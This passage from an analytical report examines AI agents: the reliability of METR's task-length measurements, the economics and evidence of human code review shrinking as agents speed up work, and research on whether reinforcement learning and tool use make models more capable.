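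The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives Mythos Preview's result as "roughly 16 hours", but that figure is better understood as a lower bound.

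An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test for the bias that would arise if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change too.

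Even a correctly estimated time horizon may be a poor measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls almost entirely within this easier range, so it probably overstates the progress of those two years compared with what came after.

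### Longer tasks and real work

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people who set the human times were as new to each project as a new employee would be, so somebody who knew the code would often be faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR relied on a small and biased sample of people, and that few of its tasks penalize mistakes or involve working with anyone else. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This is a fair warning about jobs in general but a less persuasive reason to ignore the graph, since the trend on these tasks is large and has held up under reanalysis.

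*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of tests that METR published on 20 November 2026, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the way developers train agents, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the output.

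Records from inside AI companies show a wider gap between tests and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So on OpenAI's own work, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) was probably around two hours in October. METR's figure for a model it had tested in March was at least 16 hours.

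In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam makes the same comparison at an 80% success rate. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google, while METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is four hours. Some of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR hires, so the same task counts as a much shorter one inside the company. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, and that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's graph predict. His claim that horizons are shorter on real work is well supported, but his claim about their growth rests on only a few months of data, during which OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks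 doubled.

OpenAI's averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when they monitored the training of a new model, but only 35% of the time when they launched it and 25% when they worked on code that runs finished models.

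## What is gained in time and money when the human step is removed

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still be worth using if it saves enough of people's time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised), Gwern Branwen argued that agents would usually save so much that buyers would prefer them to AI that only advises. He also argued that acting makes an AI more intelligent, but his economic argument doesn't depend on that. A buyer could prefer an agent no smarter than a tool because a person has to carry out the tool's advice.

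### Buying the result instead of the advice

Branwen first argues that customers want outcomes, and accept advice only until a machine can deliver them. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for a few microseconds. A traveller who opens Google Maps wants to reach the destination without driving. Branwen allows that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

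This applies more to errands than to choices. Someone choosing a house or a cancer treatment wants to compare the options, and may only discover what matters to them by doing so. Delegation also creates some work. A shop owner who wants a better website might spend an hour explaining what "better" means before an agent can start.

Branwen also argues that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the speed. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. Eventually it may be worth replacing the person with an AI that is worse in most respects but faster or cheaper. Growth adds to the pressure to replace people, because human overseers are hard to recruit. The US Air Force, for example, struggled to hire and keep enough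 drone pilots.

### How much one reviewer slows things down

Branwen bases the second point on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a machine takes over a share a of the time a job needs, and does that part s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 50 for work that a machine could do and 10 for a person to review the result. Then a is 50/60, and the formula gives the results below. The last column shows the results if the company drops the review.

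| Speed of the machine | Time with review | Speed-up with review | Time without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 60 min | 1 | 50 min |
| 2 times faster | 35 min | 1.7 | 25 min |
| 10 times faster | 15 min | 4 | 5 min |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 min | 5.7 | 30 seconds |
| Instantaneous | 10 min | 6 | none |

If human review takes a sixth of the total time when the machine works at a person's speed, a faster machine can never make the job more than six times faster while the review remains. The share of time saved by dropping the review grows with the machine's speed, from a sixth at a person's speed to 95% when the machine is 100 times faster. Branwen writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%, but the limit is a factor of 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%.

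The table covers one job at a time, but a person can supervise several agents at once. Suppose six agents work no faster than people do, each taking 50 minutes per job, and each job needs a ten-minute review. If the agents start ten minutes apart, the reviewer can check each job as it finishes. Together they complete six jobs an hour, as many as one instantaneous agent with the same reviewer. Running jobs in parallel therefore makes up for most of the output lost to waiting, but the reviewer still can't check more than six jobs an hour. Sixty agents that didn't wait for review would finish 72 jobs an hour, which would take one person 12 hours to review.

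The cost of human review depends on the work. A ten-minute check of a software fix due on Friday costs ten minutes of somebody's pay. But any check is too slow when an opportunity disappears within milliseconds, which is why the trading programs on Yudkowsky's list never required human approval.

### When a mistake costs more than the check

Amdahl's law leaves out mistakes. A check is worth making if

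q × d × C > r,

where q is the chance that a result contains a serious mistake, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, C is what the mistake would cost, and r is the cost of the check, including any delay. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. Suppose 2% of an agent's results contain a serious mistake and the reviewer catches half of them. The check then pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $1,000. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of its results are wrong, the threshold rises to $10,000. A hurried reviewer who catches one mistake in ten raises it too, to $5,000 at the original error rate.

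So better agents weaken the case for checking routine work, even if reviewers stay just as good. But it remains strong where C is very large, as it might be when an agent can delete a customer database or transfer a company's savings. A business with 72 results an hour and one reviewer would do best to use its six checks on the actions that are hardest to undo.

Branwen suggests that overseers can even do more harm than good. He attributes most airline accidents to human error and says it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer. Accident records are poor evidence for this because they leave out the flights that pilots saved after automatic systems failed. Chess is a fairer test because a computer playing alone can be matched against a team of people and computers.

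### Chess, trading and YouTube

In advanced chess, a player may consult a computer during the game. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the computer proposed. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people mostly limited themselves to preparing the openings.

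Other records support the direction of this story but suggest a slower decline, with people staying useful for years after computers overtook them. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and Garry Kasparov credited their win to their skill at managing the machines. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament open to every kind of player, mixed teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. Those totals don't show how many players of each kind took part, but they make it doubtful that people had become a burden by 2007. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws, so a person can add little.

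High-frequency trading fits the argument best. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied price gaps between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that track the same share index. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so nobody can approve such trades one by one. However, Budish and his colleagues considered the race for speed largely wasteful, because it affected who captured the profit more than how much there was. A firm can gain a great deal by removing the human step even if customers as a whole gain very little.

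Trading also shows what a mistake can cost. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Branwen finds the disaster unsurprising, since no profitable firm in this business could keep many people in the loop. But checking the new software before it went live, or automatically limiting its losses, would not have slowed trading.

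YouTube is a weaker example. Branwen cites its move from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 paper, Google researchers led by Minmin Chen reported that the new system increased viewing time in live tests. But no employee had been approving recommendations before the change, and viewers still chose what to click afterwards. The example shows that a company can gain by optimising for results instead of accurate predictions, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing a person. Viewing time is also YouTube's measure of success, and viewers may judge recommendations differently.

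### A company that doubled its output

Software development offers the best current test, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change and who checked it. Programmers submit changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

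The company roughly met its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The later pull requests were larger, and fewer of them were trivial, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the rise AI caused. The preferred estimate of He and colleagues is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% for adopting AI, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also warn that the company's results are better read as an upper bound, because it was close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. They contrast these results with an earlier trial in which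 AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

Review became the bottleneck, as Branwen would have predicted. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review. The remaining human reviews were also less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many without comment.

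He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These measures could miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain in five years, and the researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Even so, $856 comes to about $19 per pull request, which is probably less than half an hour of a developer's time costs. As long as that holds, a company gains more by saving people's time than by saving computation.

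Other projects have also cut back on review, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so some of these people already worked with little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in a separate sample of open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI drew no review or comment from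 anyone else, although the person who submitted the code may still have read it carefully.

### More code, but few extra releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through the later stages and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

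| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, much of it human. Two numbers determine how much of a gain gets through. The first, θ, is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. The second, σ, measures how easily that input can replace effort at the stage itself. When σ is below 1, even unlimited input multiplies the stage's output by no more than

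(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ were 5/6, matching the machine's share of the hour-long job, the limit would be the cube root of 6, or about 1.8. This is much lower than Amdahl's limit of 6 because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. In the Amdahl calculation, the person can spend the 50 minutes saved reviewing other jobs. A company that wants the larger gain therefore has to move people to the later stages. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer advises managers to do roughly this and to make teams smaller.

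The 30% gain in releases comes from the two kinds of tool that leave a developer in charge. Eastwood notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. The gain shows how much people still limit the process, but not what would happen if companies let agents release their own work.

Publishing more software might not help much. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, at very different rates, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, people may not have found them yet, or users may have no time for more apps. If users lack time, removing the programmer's last check would produce more apps that hardly anyone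 opens. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

### Profits, revenue and who has checked the figures

Evidence from outside programming is thinner and relies more on what companies report about themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. At companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eighty percent of respondents who used AI at work said it made them more productive, but only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

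The share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, so there is no sign that gains grew at the companies that already benefited. This group was more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling up agents in most parts of the business. It was also more likely to have redesigned how people work and to have decided when a person must check the output, so its success doesn't clearly support removing people. Nobody audited these answers, and respondents may not know how much of their company's profit comes from AI.

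Before the survey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more hopeful, forecasting that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes his forecast to show that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. That explanation holds even though the effect on output is still hard to find in companies' profits.

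Developers' revenue is stronger evidence of demand. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. The 2025 figure is more reliable because US rules require an audit of the annual figures in an S-1 but not of the half-year ones. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in its valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million.

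The published accounts of the filing don't divide revenue by product, so any estimate of the share from coding agents relies on less reliable figures. Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the figure for the whole company at $14 billion that month, which would make Claude Code's share about 18%. Both figures are unaudited and come from outside firms. The true share for coding agents is probably higher, since other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their coding agents.

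Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, even after allowing for those who left. This suggests that they find the product of some use. But most of them pay for the computation they use whether or not the work succeeds, so revenue measures how much work they hand over, not what they get back. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold. Growth may also be levelling off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to recover.

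Branwen was right that people would pay heavily to delegate work and that human review would become the bottleneck. So far, there is weaker evidence that delegation produces much more of what customers ultimately want. It may be too early to see the gains, since companies that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s waited years for the benefits, until they had reorganised their work. If human review is limiting the gains, the pressure to remove it will increase, as Genewein and colleagues expect for any task that still needs people. But if the limit is instead how much software, advice or analysis people can use, companies could remove every reviewer and gain little except lower wage costs.

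## Whether acting makes a system more capable

In the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agency makes a system better at learning and reasoning, in addition to saving time and money. He concludes that the best agent will be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and possibly much more so. If he is right, a developer that builds only oracles gives up quality as well as speed, and even customers who only want answers get worse ones.

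### Choices at five levels

Branwen uses "action" broadly to mean any choice a program makes that affects what it computes or learns next. He sorts these choices by how far they reach from the core of the program.

| Level | What the system chooses | What changes outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep working | Nothing |
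| Training | Which stored examples to study next, and how far to adjust its weights | Nothing |
| Data selection | Which new examples to ask for | Somebody may have to label a photo or run a test |
| Design | How many layers a network has, and similar settings | Nothing |
| Environment | Which moves or experiments to make | Anything from nothing (in a simulated game) to a bank balance |

His main example at the level of computation is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Other networks control how long they keep calculating. Their designers have to penalise each extra round of calculation, because a network trained only to minimise error would always use all the time available.

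To illustrate data selection, Branwen imagines a program that learns from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. It may learn to answer "dog" every time, and it would gain far more from additional photos of cats than of dogs. His example of acting in an environment is AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then played against itself. According to Branwen, self-play took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records.

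He gives two main reasons why such choices help. First, most examples teach a model very little because it already predicts them well. Second, records of human behaviour leave out whatever competent people avoid. In Go, for example, a ladder is a long chase that a good player abandons once it is clearly lost, so a network trained only on good players' games may respond badly when an opponent plays one out. A program that makes this mistake in its own games can learn from it.

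The other reason is that acting helps a system learn long sequences of actions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a million recordings of random movements might not contain a single success to learn from. An arm that can try things out can repeat its best attempt with small changes until it succeeds.

### Seven tests instead of a hundred

Branwen's clearest numbers come from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which every sample of a certain plastic cracks and below which none do.

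If the engineer tests samples at random temperatures, the threshold lies between the hottest sample that survived and the coolest one that cracked. After n tests, the nearest result on each side is typically about 1/n away, so locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 tests.

A program that chooses the temperatures would start at 0.5. If that sample cracks, the threshold is lower, and the next test is at 0.25. Each result halves the remaining range, so after seven tests the range is 1/2⁷, or about 0.008, wide. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error of 0.0001, a program needs roughly 10,000 random tests or 14 chosen ones.

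Branwen takes this comparison from a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles, and acknowledges that it describes a toy problem. Real tests can give wrong results. If each one is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all seven are right is 48%, and a single error can send the search into the wrong half for good. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance of success to 94%. That takes 35 tests, still far fewer than 100.

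The advantage of choosing tests can also disappear. Suppose the plastic cracks only within a narrow band of temperatures, 0.01 wide. A sample that survives then rules out only a small stretch of the scale, so even a program that chooses its tests may need about 100 of them. Choosing helps most when each result helps predict the results of many other possible tests.

### Why an agent should never do worse

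Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, in which case it is a tool. If V(π) is how well a system does when it follows a policy π (a rule for choosing what to do next), then

max V(π) over all agent policies ≥ max V(π) over all tool policies,

because every tool policy is also an agent policy, and adding options can't lower the maximum.

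This is correct, but it describes the best possible policy, not the one a developer's training will find. Branwen himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must then stop acting in those cases. He also says that where acting does help, the agent must be in use long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of finding out.

A route planner that can try unfamiliar roads illustrates the second condition. Suppose a new bridge has a one-in-five chance of saving five minutes on every trip, and otherwise trying it wastes ten minutes once. With n trips left, trying it saves 0.2 × 5n − 0.8 × 10 = n − 8 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile for a commuter but not for a tourist with three trips left. This calculation assumes that the worst outcome is a ten-minute delay. If a wrong turn could wreck the car, as with the irreversible actions Wang describes,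 later trips might never make up the loss.

Current agents have difficulty learning when not to act. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which a model that reasoned carefully and made few tool calls did better than models that called tools constantly. Branwen admits that giving a system more choices makes it harder to build and can require much more computation to train. He still expects the final performance to be better, and the gap to grow as hardware improves. He also notes that the proof allows for a tie, so someone could accept it and still believe that tool AIs are just as intelligent.

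### Choosing data and acting on the world

Most of the choices Branwen lists are very different from what worries people about agents. One reader of the essay, who worked in high-frequency trading, objected that a system picking its own training examples is very far from fully autonomous, and saw nothing frightening in a program that adjusts its own settings.

This objection seems right, and it weakens the essay's conclusion considerably. Nearly all current language models use attention, as did GPT-3, which did nothing until somebody sent it text. If attention counts as agency, GPT-3 was already partly an agent, and an oracle built from the same kind of network would be too. Choices like what to attend to may well make systems more intelligent, but oracles can make them as easily as agents can.

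Data selection comes closer to acting on the world, but a person can still carry out each step. The program that studies the plastic could display "test 0.5 next" and wait for the engineer. It would then be answer-only and still need just seven tests, because the saving comes from choosing each test based on the last result, no matter who performs it. If each test takes a day, ten minutes for the engineer to approve it adds little delay. Nobody could approve every move in the millions of games that a Go program plays against itself, but those games are simulated, so a bad move harms no one.

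Branwen answers that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Google Maps only lists routes, but drivers follow them, the traffic changes, and Google collects data on the results. He assumes that Google also constantly tests variations on its users to see which ones increase use. He therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent" whose reward is hidden. A company that adjusts an oracle after releasing it could likewise reward the oracle for its influence without intending to, which is a good reason to watch those adjustments. But the example doesn't show that influence over drivers makes Google Maps better at finding routes.

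His argument is strongest for tasks that nobody can simulate or look up in existing records. A robot learning to fold unfamiliar clothes needs to handle some of them. A program trying to persuade a particular company's customers to renew their contracts can learn only a limited amount from other companies' records.

### What prediction achieved without rewards

When Branwen first published the essay in 2016, the most impressive AI systems included game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning. Language models then became broadly capable through pretraining, which alone enabled GPT-3 to translate, summarise and write simple programs.

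In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that tools and agents would specialise more than compete. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, but he thought a model's intelligence depended mainly on the resources invested in training it. He also thought it was hard to find a better use for computation than predicting fixed data, because a system that must act and wait for a reward can't take trillions of training steps. He compared the pretrained model to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent. He estimated that the pretrained model accounted for 99.9% of the computation.

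Kokotajlo replied that the usual ways of producing either intelligence or agency tend to produce both. A network trained on many difficult tasks also learns a lot about the world. A pretrained predictor may have little agency, but it is easy to turn into an agent, as Auto-GPT had just demonstrated, and competition gives people a reason to do it. Barak did not dispute the last point. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further than Barak and holds that a predictor can be highly capable without any goals.

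Branwen's view is closer to Barak's than his title suggests. He calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it for learning to control complex things. A developer following this advice would pretrain a model first and then add RL, as developers now do.

Barak's figure of 99.9% has held up less well, as the developer xAI said it had trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with RL at "pretraining scale". A share of computation is also a poor measure of what each kind of training contributes, since a small amount of the right training might make a large difference.

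### What reinforcement learning added

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports an unusually clean test. DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training its pretrained model V3-Base with RL alone, without first showing it solutions written by people.

For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked the final answers and the format but not the reasoning. Training then compared each attempt with the others:

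advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Leaving the format aside, suppose four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

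On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. (Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9% because DeepSeek first reported the lower figure.) The model began to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own steps without being taught to. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added several stages of training to produce the finished model, R1.

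These results support Branwen's claim that systems learn a great deal from the outcomes of their own attempts, but they don't show that a system has to act on the world. R1-Zero wrote text, and a program marked it. A developer could train an oracle the same way. Because the right answer to a mathematics problem is fixed in advance, such training wouldn't reward the oracle for its effect on readers.

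DeepSeek's figures also support Barak. V3-Base learned by predicting 14.8 trillion tokens, and each prediction was checked against the actual token. Its RL training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts, and each attempt received one score. Pretraining therefore provided nearly three million checked predictions for every score in RL.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

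Because this kind of training compares a model's attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail and earn the same reward. When a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of its groups of 16 will contain a success. This training might therefore only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

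*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average success rate from 2% to 30%. With 128 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages 50% because it almost always solves the first and never solves the second.

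Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts gradually fell.

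They also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did expand the range of problems it could solve. Distillation is ordinary prediction of fixed text, so this result seems to support Barak's view. But the text in their main example came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned much of its skill through RL, so trial and error had helped produce the data.

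Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that pass@k counts lucky answers, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, an RL-trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

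A reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.49 above this and flawed ones 0.21 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The calculation only applies if some attempts already contain sound reasoning, so it doesn't explain how reinforcement learning could produce reasoning that the original model never used.

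Luck may not explain the results of Yue and colleagues. They checked by hand the hardest problems that the original model had solved on one test, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25. On a harder test, they found one for five of six. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues used another AI model to check the reasoning, and a model that occasionally accepts bad reasoning has many chances to do so in 1,024 attempts.

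Later work suggests that RL can add some abilities while removing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of problems that it could solve before. Training only on the hardest group of problems avoided the overall loss, and training on easier ones could make it worse. This fits Branwen's claim that the choice of training examples matters. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning* still calls the limits of pretrained models "largely unbreached", though it describes new methods meant to overcome them.

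The dispute matters less for most users than for theory. Somebody with 128 answers to a legal question can't easily tell which one is right, so a model that is usually right the first time is far more useful. Reliability matters even more for agents, because their errors compound across steps. RL can therefore turn a model that was too erratic into a useful agent, even if it teaches the model nothing new.

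### The same model with and without tools

R1-Zero learned by trial and error but had no tools. The most direct way to measure what tools add is to test the same model with and without them. OpenAI published such a comparison when it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. On the 2025 AIME, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% when it could write and run Python programs, while o3 scored 88.9% and 98.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, o3 went from 20.3% to 24.9% with Python and a web browser.

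The tools clearly helped, but an answer-only system can run calculations and read web pages too. The scores show what a system gains from computing and looking things up, not whether it would also gain from permission to send emails or spend money.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might teach models more if they could interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a small model with seven billion weights that could search a collection of paragraphs. They trained one copy to imitate expert solutions to 200 problems, and another by RL on the same problems. Each version had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each version solved at least once.

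| Type of question | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

An example of the last type is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The model has to find out who directed the film before it can search for that person. If it can search only once and doesn't already know the director, more attempts won't help.

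On these questions, the RL-trained model solved five that the original never did and failed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of what the model can do. The evidence is thin, because chance alone would split six changed questions at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. In mathematics, where they expected no effect, the model gained three questions and lost three. The difference between RL and imitation is more convincing. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, and the imitator solved one that the RL-trained model couldn't. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

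The imitator's drop from 77 to 73 also illustrates the conditions on Branwen's proof. The imitator had the same search tool as the original model and extra training in how to use it, yet it could solve fewer of these questions. According to Zhai and colleagues, the RL-trained model mostly improved at using what it found and favoured strategies that the original model already had.

### Agents that do AI research

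Branwen's design level includes AI that helps build better AI. He meant programs that search for good network designs, and he quotes a 2019 forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet that automated search would replace hand-made design tricks within ten years. Since then, general-purpose agents have taken on much more of the work of building AI, including writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.

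Repeating other people's work is one of the simpler parts of research. CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful preparation for original research, but it doesn't require new ideas.

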